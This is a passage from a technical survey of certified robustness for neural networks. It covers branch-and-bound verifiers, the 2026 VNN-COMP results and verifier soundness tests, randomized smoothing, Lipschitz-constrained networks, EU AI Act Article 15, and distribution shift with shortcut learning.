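Branch-and-bound turns these fast bounds into a complete method for ReLU networks. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole perturbation set. If the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem in two and repeats the process on each part, stopping on a part once its bound is good enough. It can split the range of an input, which suits the aircraft networks because they have only five inputs. For images, verifiers usually split on a neuron, so that one part covers the case where the neuron is active and the other the case where it is inactive. Only undecided neurons, whose possible sums include both positive and negative values, need a split.

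In the worst case, each undecided neuron doubles the number of parts, so 10 undecided neurons give 1,024 parts and 40 give about a trillion. A larger ε widens the range of every neuron's sum, which tends to leave more neurons undecided.

Better bounds can greatly reduce the number of splits needed. Suppose a network adds up the absolute values of k separate inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the task is to prove that the output is at most 1.5k. Interval bounds give an upper bound of 2k. Splitting one input at zero lowers this by only 1 in each half, so every part of the problem needs k/2 such splits, which makes 2^(k/2) parts. For k = 20 that is 1,024 parts, and for k = 100 it is about 10¹⁵. Linear bounds give an upper bound of k, which is enough for the proof without any splitting.

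The number of undecided neurons depends on both what a network computes and how it is written. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have more undecided neurons without changing its output for any input. Its developers use it to make old test problems harder for new verifiers.

Verification methods have become much faster on the aircraft networks. Verifying one property of these networks originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers each solved all 186 standard problems on these networks within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

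### The limit of bounding neurons one at a time

Salman and colleagues investigated how much tighter linear bounds could get without splitting. The triangle is the tightest convex shape around a single ReLU, so no method that relaxes each neuron separately can give a tighter bound than the best one obtained from all the triangles together. They computed this best bound for many networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which took more than 22 years of processor time.

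The best relaxation was only slightly better than faster methods. The smallest adversarial change that PGD found was consistently 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change the relaxation could prove safe. For example, if the relaxation proved an image safe up to a change of 0.02, the smallest change at which PGD found an error might be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.10. PGD can miss smaller changes, so this gap alone does not show that the relaxation is inaccurate. But where exact answers were available, the best relaxation was not much closer to them either.

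The four-neuron network above shows why. Each triangle is as tight as possible, but together they allow a combination of outputs that no input produces. Two ways past this limit are splitting and adding constraints, known as cutting planes, that link several neurons. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but treats its output as a function of all its separate inputs instead of only their weighted sum. This relaxation is tighter than the triangle and proved substantially more images robust.

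### Training networks that are easier to verify

Salman and colleagues also note that the time an exact verifier needs depends heavily on how the network was trained. Certified training uses this by including a provable bound in the training objective. It computes interval bounds on the scores instead of running an attack, then uses the loss that would result if the true label had the lowest score the bounds allow and every wrong label had the highest. This loss is never below the true worst-case loss, so lowering it makes the network provably more robust.

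Because intervals are loose, this objective penalises a network for errors that no input can cause, which lowers the network's accuracy. A recent method, MTL-IBP, reduces the problem by combining the interval loss with the ordinary adversarial loss. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, used it to train six networks that he describes as state of the art, then ran a leading verifier on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64 × 64 photographs.

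| Dataset and budget (ℓ∞) | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

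At 8/255, the best certified accuracy is less than half of the 73.71% that the most robust adversarially trained network on RobustBench keeps under attack (or of the disputed record of 75.28%). The timeouts suggest that the verifier accounts for little of this gap. If every image that was neither certified nor timed out is vulnerable, the standard network's true robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%, so a perfect verifier could add at most 1.34 points. The network is easy to verify but not very robust, and known attacks succeed against it far more often than against the adversarially trained one. Part of the difference probably comes from the 300 million synthetic images used to train the adversarially trained network.

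The limits of verification matter more at 2/255, where the same reasoning puts the standard network's true robust accuracy between 66.04% and 72.62% and the wide network's between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts timed out, using about 35 days of computing time without producing an answer.

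### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits within one benchmark normally add up to at most six hours. All verifiers run on rented computers that cost the same. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores nothing. The best verifier on each benchmark gets a score of 100, and the others get proportionate scores.

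The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The last column of the table counts both wrong answers and cases where a tool reported a violation without supplying a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
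| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch-and-bound and runs on a graphics processor. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools and also places it first. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University call it "vibe-coded" because an AI system, Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote it under their direction over two months, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Bak is also a co-author of the competition report.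 Vibecheck solved 92% of the problems, while α,β-CROWN, which its developers have built up over a series of papers since 2018, solved 94%.

Agate's 955 errors are weak evidence about its proofs. Its author reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples, so even correct findings of violations counted as errors. SuperSimple deliberately runs only PGD and then CROWN-style bounds, with no splitting. It still solved 46% of the problems, which suggests that many of them are no longer hard.

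### How large the networks and the changes are

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 problems in the VGG-16 benchmark, in which the adversary could change anything from a single pixel to the whole image.

However, parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Another benchmark used two small vision transformers, each with about 70,000 parameters, and allowed changes of at most 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties. The designers had removed every problem that simple linear bounds could solve, so these were harder than average, but VGG-16 has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as either network. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, such as multiplying two computed values.

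The MetaRoom benchmark tests a more physical disturbance, in which a robot's camera moves slightly while the robot recognises indoor objects. Typical limits are a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Three tools settled 99 of the 100 problems, with 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples. The benchmark gives each pixel a range that covers its values during the movement, and the verifier treats these ranges as independent. The ranges therefore allow many images that no camera position would produce, so the 6 counterexamples do not necessarily correspond to real movements. The 93 proofs do cover the real movements within these limits, but a robot's camera will normally move much more than a hundredth of a millimetre.

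### Rounding errors

Most verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, but the hardware that runs the network rounds its results. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven decimal digits, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two processors that add up a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore get slightly different scores from the same network. If a verifier proves that the smallest margin is 0.000001, but rounding can change the scores by 0.00001, the deployed network may still misclassify an image that the proof covers.

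Rounding in the verifier's own calculations can also push a computed bound to the wrong side of the true value. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up prevents this. PyRAT's developers say that it remains sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. In 2017, Katz and colleagues suggested that a verifier could repeat its final calculations in exact arithmetic.

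Rounding also makes it harder to tell which tool is right when two disagree. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample even if it violated the constraints by up to a fixed tolerance. This effectively enlarged the perturbation set, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the original set.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted inputs. The organisers check it by running the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output is within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but tools that claimed a proof lose none. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the standard software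 also rounds and a different version could reverse a borderline result.

### Testing whether verifiers are sound

A verifier can also be wrong because of an ordinary programming error, and the competition's scoring often cannot detect this. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof earns full points.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 the verifier Marabou claimed proofs for every problem in the vision transformer benchmark, and that the organisers later found these proofs unsound. The 2026 results on the same benchmark look similar. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN and 111 for Vibecheck. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received the maximum score. Its proofs may be correct, but on a benchmark of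 CIFAR-100 networks ACT proved only 35 properties while α,β-CROWN proved 127, so the result deserves an independent check. SobolBox is a clearer case, because it estimates a network's output range from sampled inputs and its author states that its claims of safety are unsound. It still got the maximum score on two benchmarks.

Zhou and colleagues wanted problems with known counterexamples that verifiers could not easily find. They trained 26 small networks on random data to misclassify certain chosen points inside the perturbation sets and to withstand PGD everywhere else in them. To make the planted errors hard to notice, they trained the networks to score the wrong label only slightly above the correct one. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and kept the 206 planted counterexamples that no attack had found. On two networks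 that they examined closely, these points were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary, while the perturbation budgets were 0.2 and 0.5.

Any tool that reports a proof on one of these problems must be wrong. The test exposed errors in three of the four verifiers tested. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported false proofs on networks with an average-pooling layer, which replaces small blocks of values with their means. Both tools use a software library that treated neighbouring blocks as if they never overlapped, an error its developers have since fixed. Comparing the two tools with each other would not have revealed the error on problems where both reported a false proof. The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs on 19 of the 20 vision transformer problems, and the cause is still unknown.

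The 2026 competition included a new benchmark of 60 problems of this type. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and proved 14 properties, but it also made its only error of the competition, which kept it from first place on the benchmark. NeuralSAT made eight errors.

Such tests can show that a verifier is unsound but not that it is sound, because they cover only the errors that someone thought to plant. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a verifier's claim of safety usually comes without a proof that another program could check. Some verifiers can already produce such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require them from every tool.

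## Guarantees from added noise and from limits on sensitivity

Two other kinds of certificate scale to much larger networks than branch-and-bound does. Randomized smoothing, which works with any network, adds noise to the input and certifies the majority answer. Lipschitz certificates rely on networks whose scores provably cannot change quickly as the input changes. Both mostly cover input changes measured in the ℓ2 norm.

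### A vote among noisy copies

Smoothing turns an existing classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image x, g adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs f on many such noisy copies, and returns the most common label. Let p be the probability that f gives this label to a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is above one half, g gives the same answer for every altered image within an ℓ2 distance of

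R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a 99% majority gives a radius of about 1.16, and a 90% majority gives 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst classifier consistent with the vote. Suppose f labels a share p of the noisy copies "cat", and an adversary shifts the image by δ.

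1. The cloud of noisy copies moves by δ and keeps its shape. Points far along the direction of δ become more probable, and points far in the opposite direction become less probable.
2. The worst possible f gives the label "cat" to the points that lose the most probability, until they make up a share p of the original cloud. These points fill one side of a flat boundary, which lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x in the direction of δ.
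3. The shift brings the centre of the cloud closer to this boundary by the length of δ, so the share of "cat" votes falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other f with the same p keeps at least as many votes.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a shift of length 0.5 can lower the vote to 91% at worst, and a shift of length 1.16 can lower it to 50%. A linear classifier reaches this worst case, and the formula gives the exact distance from the input to its decision boundary, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone.

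An ordinary network can tolerate random noise and still fail under tiny adversarial changes. Smoothing protects against such changes because its noise is far larger than they are. An ImageNet image has 150,528 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194, roughly a hundred times the largest radius that Cohen and colleagues' procedure can certify at that noise level.

### What the samples can prove

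Cohen and colleagues cannot compute p exactly for a deep network, so they estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top label, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that label appears. They use the count to compute a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and put this bound into the formula. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

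The number of samples limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993. For σ = 0.5 this gives a radius of about 1.9. Reaching 2.5 at the same noise level would take about 24 million unanimous copies.

More noise gives a larger certified radius but makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on noisy ImageNet photographs and ran certification on 500 test images. With σ = 0.25, clean accuracy was 67%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 49%. With σ = 0.5, clean accuracy was 57%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 was 37%. With σ = 1.0, clean accuracy was 44%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 3.0 was 12%.

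A smoothing certificate has a small chance of being false. If that chance is 0.1% per image, the expected number of false certificates among 50,000 images is up to 50. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), a paper on Lipschitz certificates, argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that a lower error rate would take many more samples. The radius formula suggests that the claim about samples is overstated. When 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label and σ = 0.5, lowering the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius only from 1.91 to 1.82.

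Another gap is that the theorem applies to g, which takes the exact majority, while the program people run estimates that majority from a sample. Cohen and colleagues point out that an adversary can push an image to a near tie, where the program keeps abstaining even though g's label has not changed.

### The cost, and what cheaper methods give up

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics processor. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 images in the standard test collection would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of the image, and took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

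Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image. They compare its predictions with real vote shares on held-out images and subtract a safety margin chosen so that the predictions are rarely too high. One pass through this network replaces 10,000 noisy passes. On four image datasets, the share of images certified with the right label was within 0.84 percentage points of the share under ordinary smoothing.

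However, the guarantee is weaker than in ordinary smoothing, where the chance of error comes only from the random noise and the 0.1% limit therefore holds for any image. Park and colleagues' limit holds for an image drawn at random from the same distribution as the held-out images, and their main tests allowed a failure rate of 25%. An image that an adversary has altered does not come from that distribution, so the limit does not apply to a certificate computed from it.

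*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) deals with altered images explicitly. Its method assumes only that the original image resembles the calibration images, and it limits how often it approves an input whose label an adversary has changed. In the ImageNet test, the limit was 5%. Certification took one pass instead of 1,950, or 51 instead of 2,000 counting the passes that choose the label. At a radius of 0.14, the method approved 56.11% of images, compared with 70.06% for ordinary smoothing. The 5% is an average over inputs, so errors could be much more common in one class than in another.

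A third shortcut looks less sound. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) treats the network as linear near the image, calculates how widely noise would spread its scores, and draws samples from a simple distribution fitted to that spread. This cut the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds. But the confidence bound covers only the sampling from the fitted distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes.

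The paper's results suggest a large difference between the real votes and the approximation. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, with σ = 0.5, real votes certified the right label on 8.4% of images, while the approximation certified it on 85.4%. Both figures are meant to describe the majority vote of the same kind of network, so most of the extra certificates are probably false for the real votes. Noise of this size has a typical length of about 28 on CIFAR-10, and a linear approximation is hard to trust that far from the original image.

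### Why noise suits ℓ∞ badly

An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets all d colour values change by ε at once, so the total change can have an ℓ2 length of ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes. For ImageNet, √d is about 388, so the radius of 1.9 from a unanimous vote covers a change of only about 1.25/255 in every colour value.

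Covering the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. Certifying that radius with 100,000 samples requires σ of at least 1.6, so the noise added to a typical colour value would exceed the range from black to full brightness.

Other kinds of noise do not seem to solve the problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise distribution that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every base classifier must have a standard deviation of order ε√d in 99% of the coordinates, though the exact size also depends on how far the top label leads. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that if the noise is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, no distribution gives an essentially better dependence on d than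 Gaussian noise. These results do not rule out methods that use information about the classifier beyond its votes.

Dimension is less of a problem for ℓ2, although some papers suggest otherwise. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on the ℓ2 radius that contains the factor 5/√d. The bound multiplies this factor by roughly the typical length of the noise, which is σ√d for Gaussian noise, so the dimension cancels and leaves about 5σ. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images can tolerate a larger σ, because a classifier can average out the noise over neighbouring pixels.

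### Networks whose scores cannot change quickly

A Lipschitz certificate needs no sampling. Take the margin h(x), the true label's lead over the best wrong label. If no change of ℓ2 length r can alter the lead over any label by more than K · r, then no change shorter than

h(x)/K

can make the network answer wrongly. In a network whose whole list of scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the difference between two scores has a constant of at most √2. A margin of 0.2 then gives a radius of 0.14, or about 36/255. The calculation takes a single pass through the network, and the result is certain, apart from rounding errors.

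Finding a small enough K is difficult. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. This product is easy to compute but often far too large, because it is exact only when the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million, and the guaranteed radius is about 0.0000005 when the true radius is 0.5.

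Orthogonal layers avoid this. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input and preserves distances in every direction, so each orthogonal layer, and any chain of them, has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Between these layers, the network needs nonlinear steps that never increase a distance. LipNeXt, designed by Hu and colleagues, takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged.

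Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to be slow because an ordinary gradient step makes them slightly non-orthogonal. LipNeXt instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation, which it approximates with the first few terms of a series. Once per pass through the data, it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

Image networks usually combine neighbouring pixels with convolutions, which compute weighted sums over small patches. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. The proof assumes that pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Removing the shifts reduced the clean accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from 85.0% to 62.2%.

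The table shows the largest networks for each dataset. The CIFAR-10 network was also trained on synthetic images, and the ImageNet networks were trained separately for each radius.

| Dataset | Parameters | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
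| ImageNet | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the best earlier Lipschitz network had a certified accuracy of 14.2% on ImageNet at a radius of 1. The improvement over earlier networks is smaller at a radius of 36/255, because one with 86 million parameters had already reached 40.7% using synthetic images.

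Smoothing still achieves higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt, but LipNeXt is faster and its guarantees hold with certainty. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used smoothing on a much smaller network and reached 37% certified accuracy at a radius of 1. Smoothing reached 56.08% at a radius of 0.14 in Zargarbashi and colleagues' tests, although they allowed a higher chance of error.

The radii are also very small for images of this size. A radius of 36/255 lets an adversary change one colour value by 36 brightness steps, or 1,296 of the 150,528 values by one step each. A perturbation that changes every value by one step has an ℓ2 length of about 1.5, which is larger than both radii in the ImageNet results.

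### What lies outside a certificate

Many harmless-looking changes are far outside any of these radii. In an ImageNet-sized picture, 224 pixels high, with a black left half and a white right half, moving the edge one pixel to the side changes 672 colour values from one extreme to the other. The ℓ2 length of this change is about 26. The largest radius that smoothing can certify with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples is less than a thirteenth of that.

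Separate certificates for each input do not guarantee robustness when both inputs change, either. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, study safety filters that judge an image and a text together, since the two can be harmless alone but harmful in combination. One certificate may cover changes to the image and another changes to the text, each assuming that the other input stays fixed. An adversary who changes both can stay within each limit and still alter the decision, because both changes reduce the decision's lead over the alternative. Delattre and colleagues derive a joint certificate that covers simultaneous changes to both inputs.

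Certified accuracy is also measured on labelled test images. A system in use can compute a certificate for each new image, and if an adversary has altered the image by less than the certified radius, the original would have received the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, and the system has no label to check it against. A network that confidently mistakes a lorry for open sky can get a large certified radius for that mistake. How often this happens depends on the images the system receives, so certified accuracy on ImageNet cannot show how often it would happen with a camera on a foggy road.

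The specification may also be wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues' raters found that some images altered by up to 8/255 no longer show their original class. A proof that covers such images guarantees, in part, that the network's prediction stays the same when it should change. A certificate also takes the trained weights as given, so it cannot rule out a backdoor whose trigger is larger than the certified radius.

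Finally, a proof about a mathematical function may not hold for the larger system that contains it. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines a seemingly harmless addition to smoothing, a filter that discards noisy copies on which the network is not confident. Suppose the filter discards nine in ten copies and 90% of the rest are labelled "cat". The usual formula with p = 0.9 gives a comfortable radius, but only 9% of all the copies were both kept and labelled "cat". The proof relies on a fixed set of points whose probability changes slowly as the image shifts. The share of "cat" labels among the kept copies does not meet this condition, because the number of kept copies changes too.

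Khilji and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the formula certifies a radius of 0.19 although the answer changes at a distance of 0.10. They also found label changes inside the supposedly certified radii of a filter that other researchers had released. Counting discarded copies in the total gives a valid but often smaller radius.

### What an authority would need

For large passenger aircraft, authorities expect a failure that would be catastrophic to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a smoothed classifier on board certified ten images a second, with a 0.1% chance of error for each, it could produce up to 36 false certificates an hour on average. Reducing the rate to one false certificate in a billion hours would lower the largest certifiable radius at σ = 0.5 only from 1.91 to about 1.71. The statistical error is therefore manageable, although the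 computation is far too slow for use in flight.

The authority also needs to know how often the whole function fails in the conditions that aircraft will meet, including on images without a certificate and on certified images with the wrong label. The certificate does not provide this failure rate, which is harder to establish. Testing alone cannot show that the rate is as low as required, because that would take about three billion hours without a failure for 95% confidence. Katz and colleagues' collision-avoidance property is closer to what an authority could use, because it is a requirement that a pilot would recognise.

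European law requires robustness in much more general terms. Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address with measures suited to the system's risks and context. The article does not prescribe a norm, a budget or a minimum certified accuracy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in this article and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models.

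Article 15 does not apply yet. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the article. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The regulation also amended EU civil aviation law, which helps determine how the EU regulates AI inside aircraft, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

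## When the data change without an adversary

Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a system receives in use. It takes three main forms, which call for different remedies.

### Three kinds of change

In a *covariate shift*, some inputs become more or less common, but the relation between input and label stays the same. This can happen when a hospital starts to see older patients. In a *label shift*, the mix of classes changes, as when an illness becomes more common, but each class looks the same as before. In *concept drift*, the relation between input and label changes, so the same scan now calls for a different diagnosis.

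Without further assumptions, no method can cope with all three. Suppose that half the patients in the training data are ill, and that a scan shows spots in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. The best rule is to follow the spots, which is right 80% of the time. At a new hospital, 74% of scans show spots, and nobody has labelled any of them yet. Each of these explanations fits:

| What changed | Share ill, with spots | Share ill, without spots | Best rule |
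|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 80% | 20% | Follow the spots |
| Mix of classes (90% are now ill) | 97% | 69% | Answer "ill" for everyone |
| Relation between spots and illness | 30% | 20% | Answer "healthy" for everyone |

The unlabelled scans look the same in all three cases. A method given only the old data and these scans must produce the same rule in all three, and that rule will be wrong in at least two of them. *ALSA* (2025), which estimates a model's accuracy on shifted data without labels, acknowledges that no such method can be correct under all conditions.

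Assuming a particular kind of shift makes the problem manageable. An engineer who assumes a covariate shift can give more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs, if there are any. One who assumes a label shift can work out from the 74% that nine in ten patients are now ill. Concept drift generally requires new labels.

### A background that predicts the label

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built in 2019 by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Its 4,795 training images fall into four groups:

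| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of these images correctly, or 95%. A network can learn this rule and then memorise the other 240 images. Testing on held-out images with the same proportions would barely reveal the problem, but the rule is wrong about every waterbird on land. If all four groups were equally common, the rule would be right half the time.

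Unlike many non-robust features, this shortcut is plainly visible to people. (A reinforcement-learning agent can pick up a wrong goal in a similar way.)

*Worst-group accuracy* exposes the problem. It is the lowest accuracy in any group,

min P( f(x) = y | group g ), where the minimum runs over the groups g.

The background rule has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, its average accuracy was about 97% and its worst-group accuracy was about 60%.

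Group-robust training minimises the highest average loss in any group instead of the overall average:

min max E[ L(θ, x, y) | group g ], where the minimum is over the weights θ and the maximum over the groups.

In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when that group's loss is high, and trains on the weighted loss. If a large network fits every training image, the loss is close to zero in all groups, including the group of 56 waterbirds on land, so reweighting has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues had to add a strong penalty on large network weights, which brought worst-group accuracy to about 85%.

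The method also needs a group label for every training image, so someone must first suspect that the background matters and then record it for all 4,795 images. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) call this impractical for the web-scale data used to train vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images.

They looked for shortcuts in the models' errors instead. From 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, they selected 124 in which a misleading cue, such as an open umbrella on a sunny day, seemed to have caused the error. They generated ten images with each cue and ten without it, and kept a question only if the cue lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 percentage points or more.

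None of the 15 models tested scored above 37.9% on the original 124 questions, which is below the 40.7% expected from guessing. Part of this result comes from how the questions were selected, since GPT-4o had already failed all of them. The generated images are a somewhat fairer test for models that played no part in the selection. One such model, OpenAI's o3, scored 50.0% on generated images with the cue, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

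Training a model on examples of many shortcuts seems to help it avoid new ones. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on the generated images for some of the shortcuts, and its accuracy on the others rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. But its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%, perhaps because cues like the umbrella usually lead to the right answer.

### Corrupted images

The best-known test of artificial damage is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. It applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, to ImageNet's test photographs at five levels of severity. If E(s, c) is a network's error rate for corruption c at severity s, its *corruption error* is

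CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c), where both sums run over the five severities.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average over all 15. A *relative* version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, and it can lead to a very different conclusion. Suppose AlexNet's error rate is 44% on clean images and 74% in fog, averaged over the severities, and a newer network's rates are 24% and 54%. The newer network's corruption error is 54/74, or 73%, which suggests it is more robust. Its relative corruption error is 30/30, or 100%, because fog adds 30 points to both error rates. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness had barely changed between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNets.

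Artificial corruptions are useful only if they help to predict real failures. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 44 classifiers with photographs of images on screens and on paper. For each classifier, the study ranked the images it labelled correctly by how much probability it gave the true class under artificial corruption. The fifth with the lowest probabilities contained 67% of the failures on mild screen photographs and 45% of those on mild print photographs. Ranking by confidence on the clean image found 58% and 36%, and a random fifth would contain about 20%. The corruptions therefore help to predict real failures, but a tester who checked only the lowest-ranked fifth would still miss more than half of the failures on mild print photographs.

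### Freshly collected and field data

In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set, now called ImageNet-V2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it, although nobody had meant to make the images harder. The best models on the old images were generally still the best on the new ones, which is evidence against the idea that years of tuning models on the old test set caused the drop.

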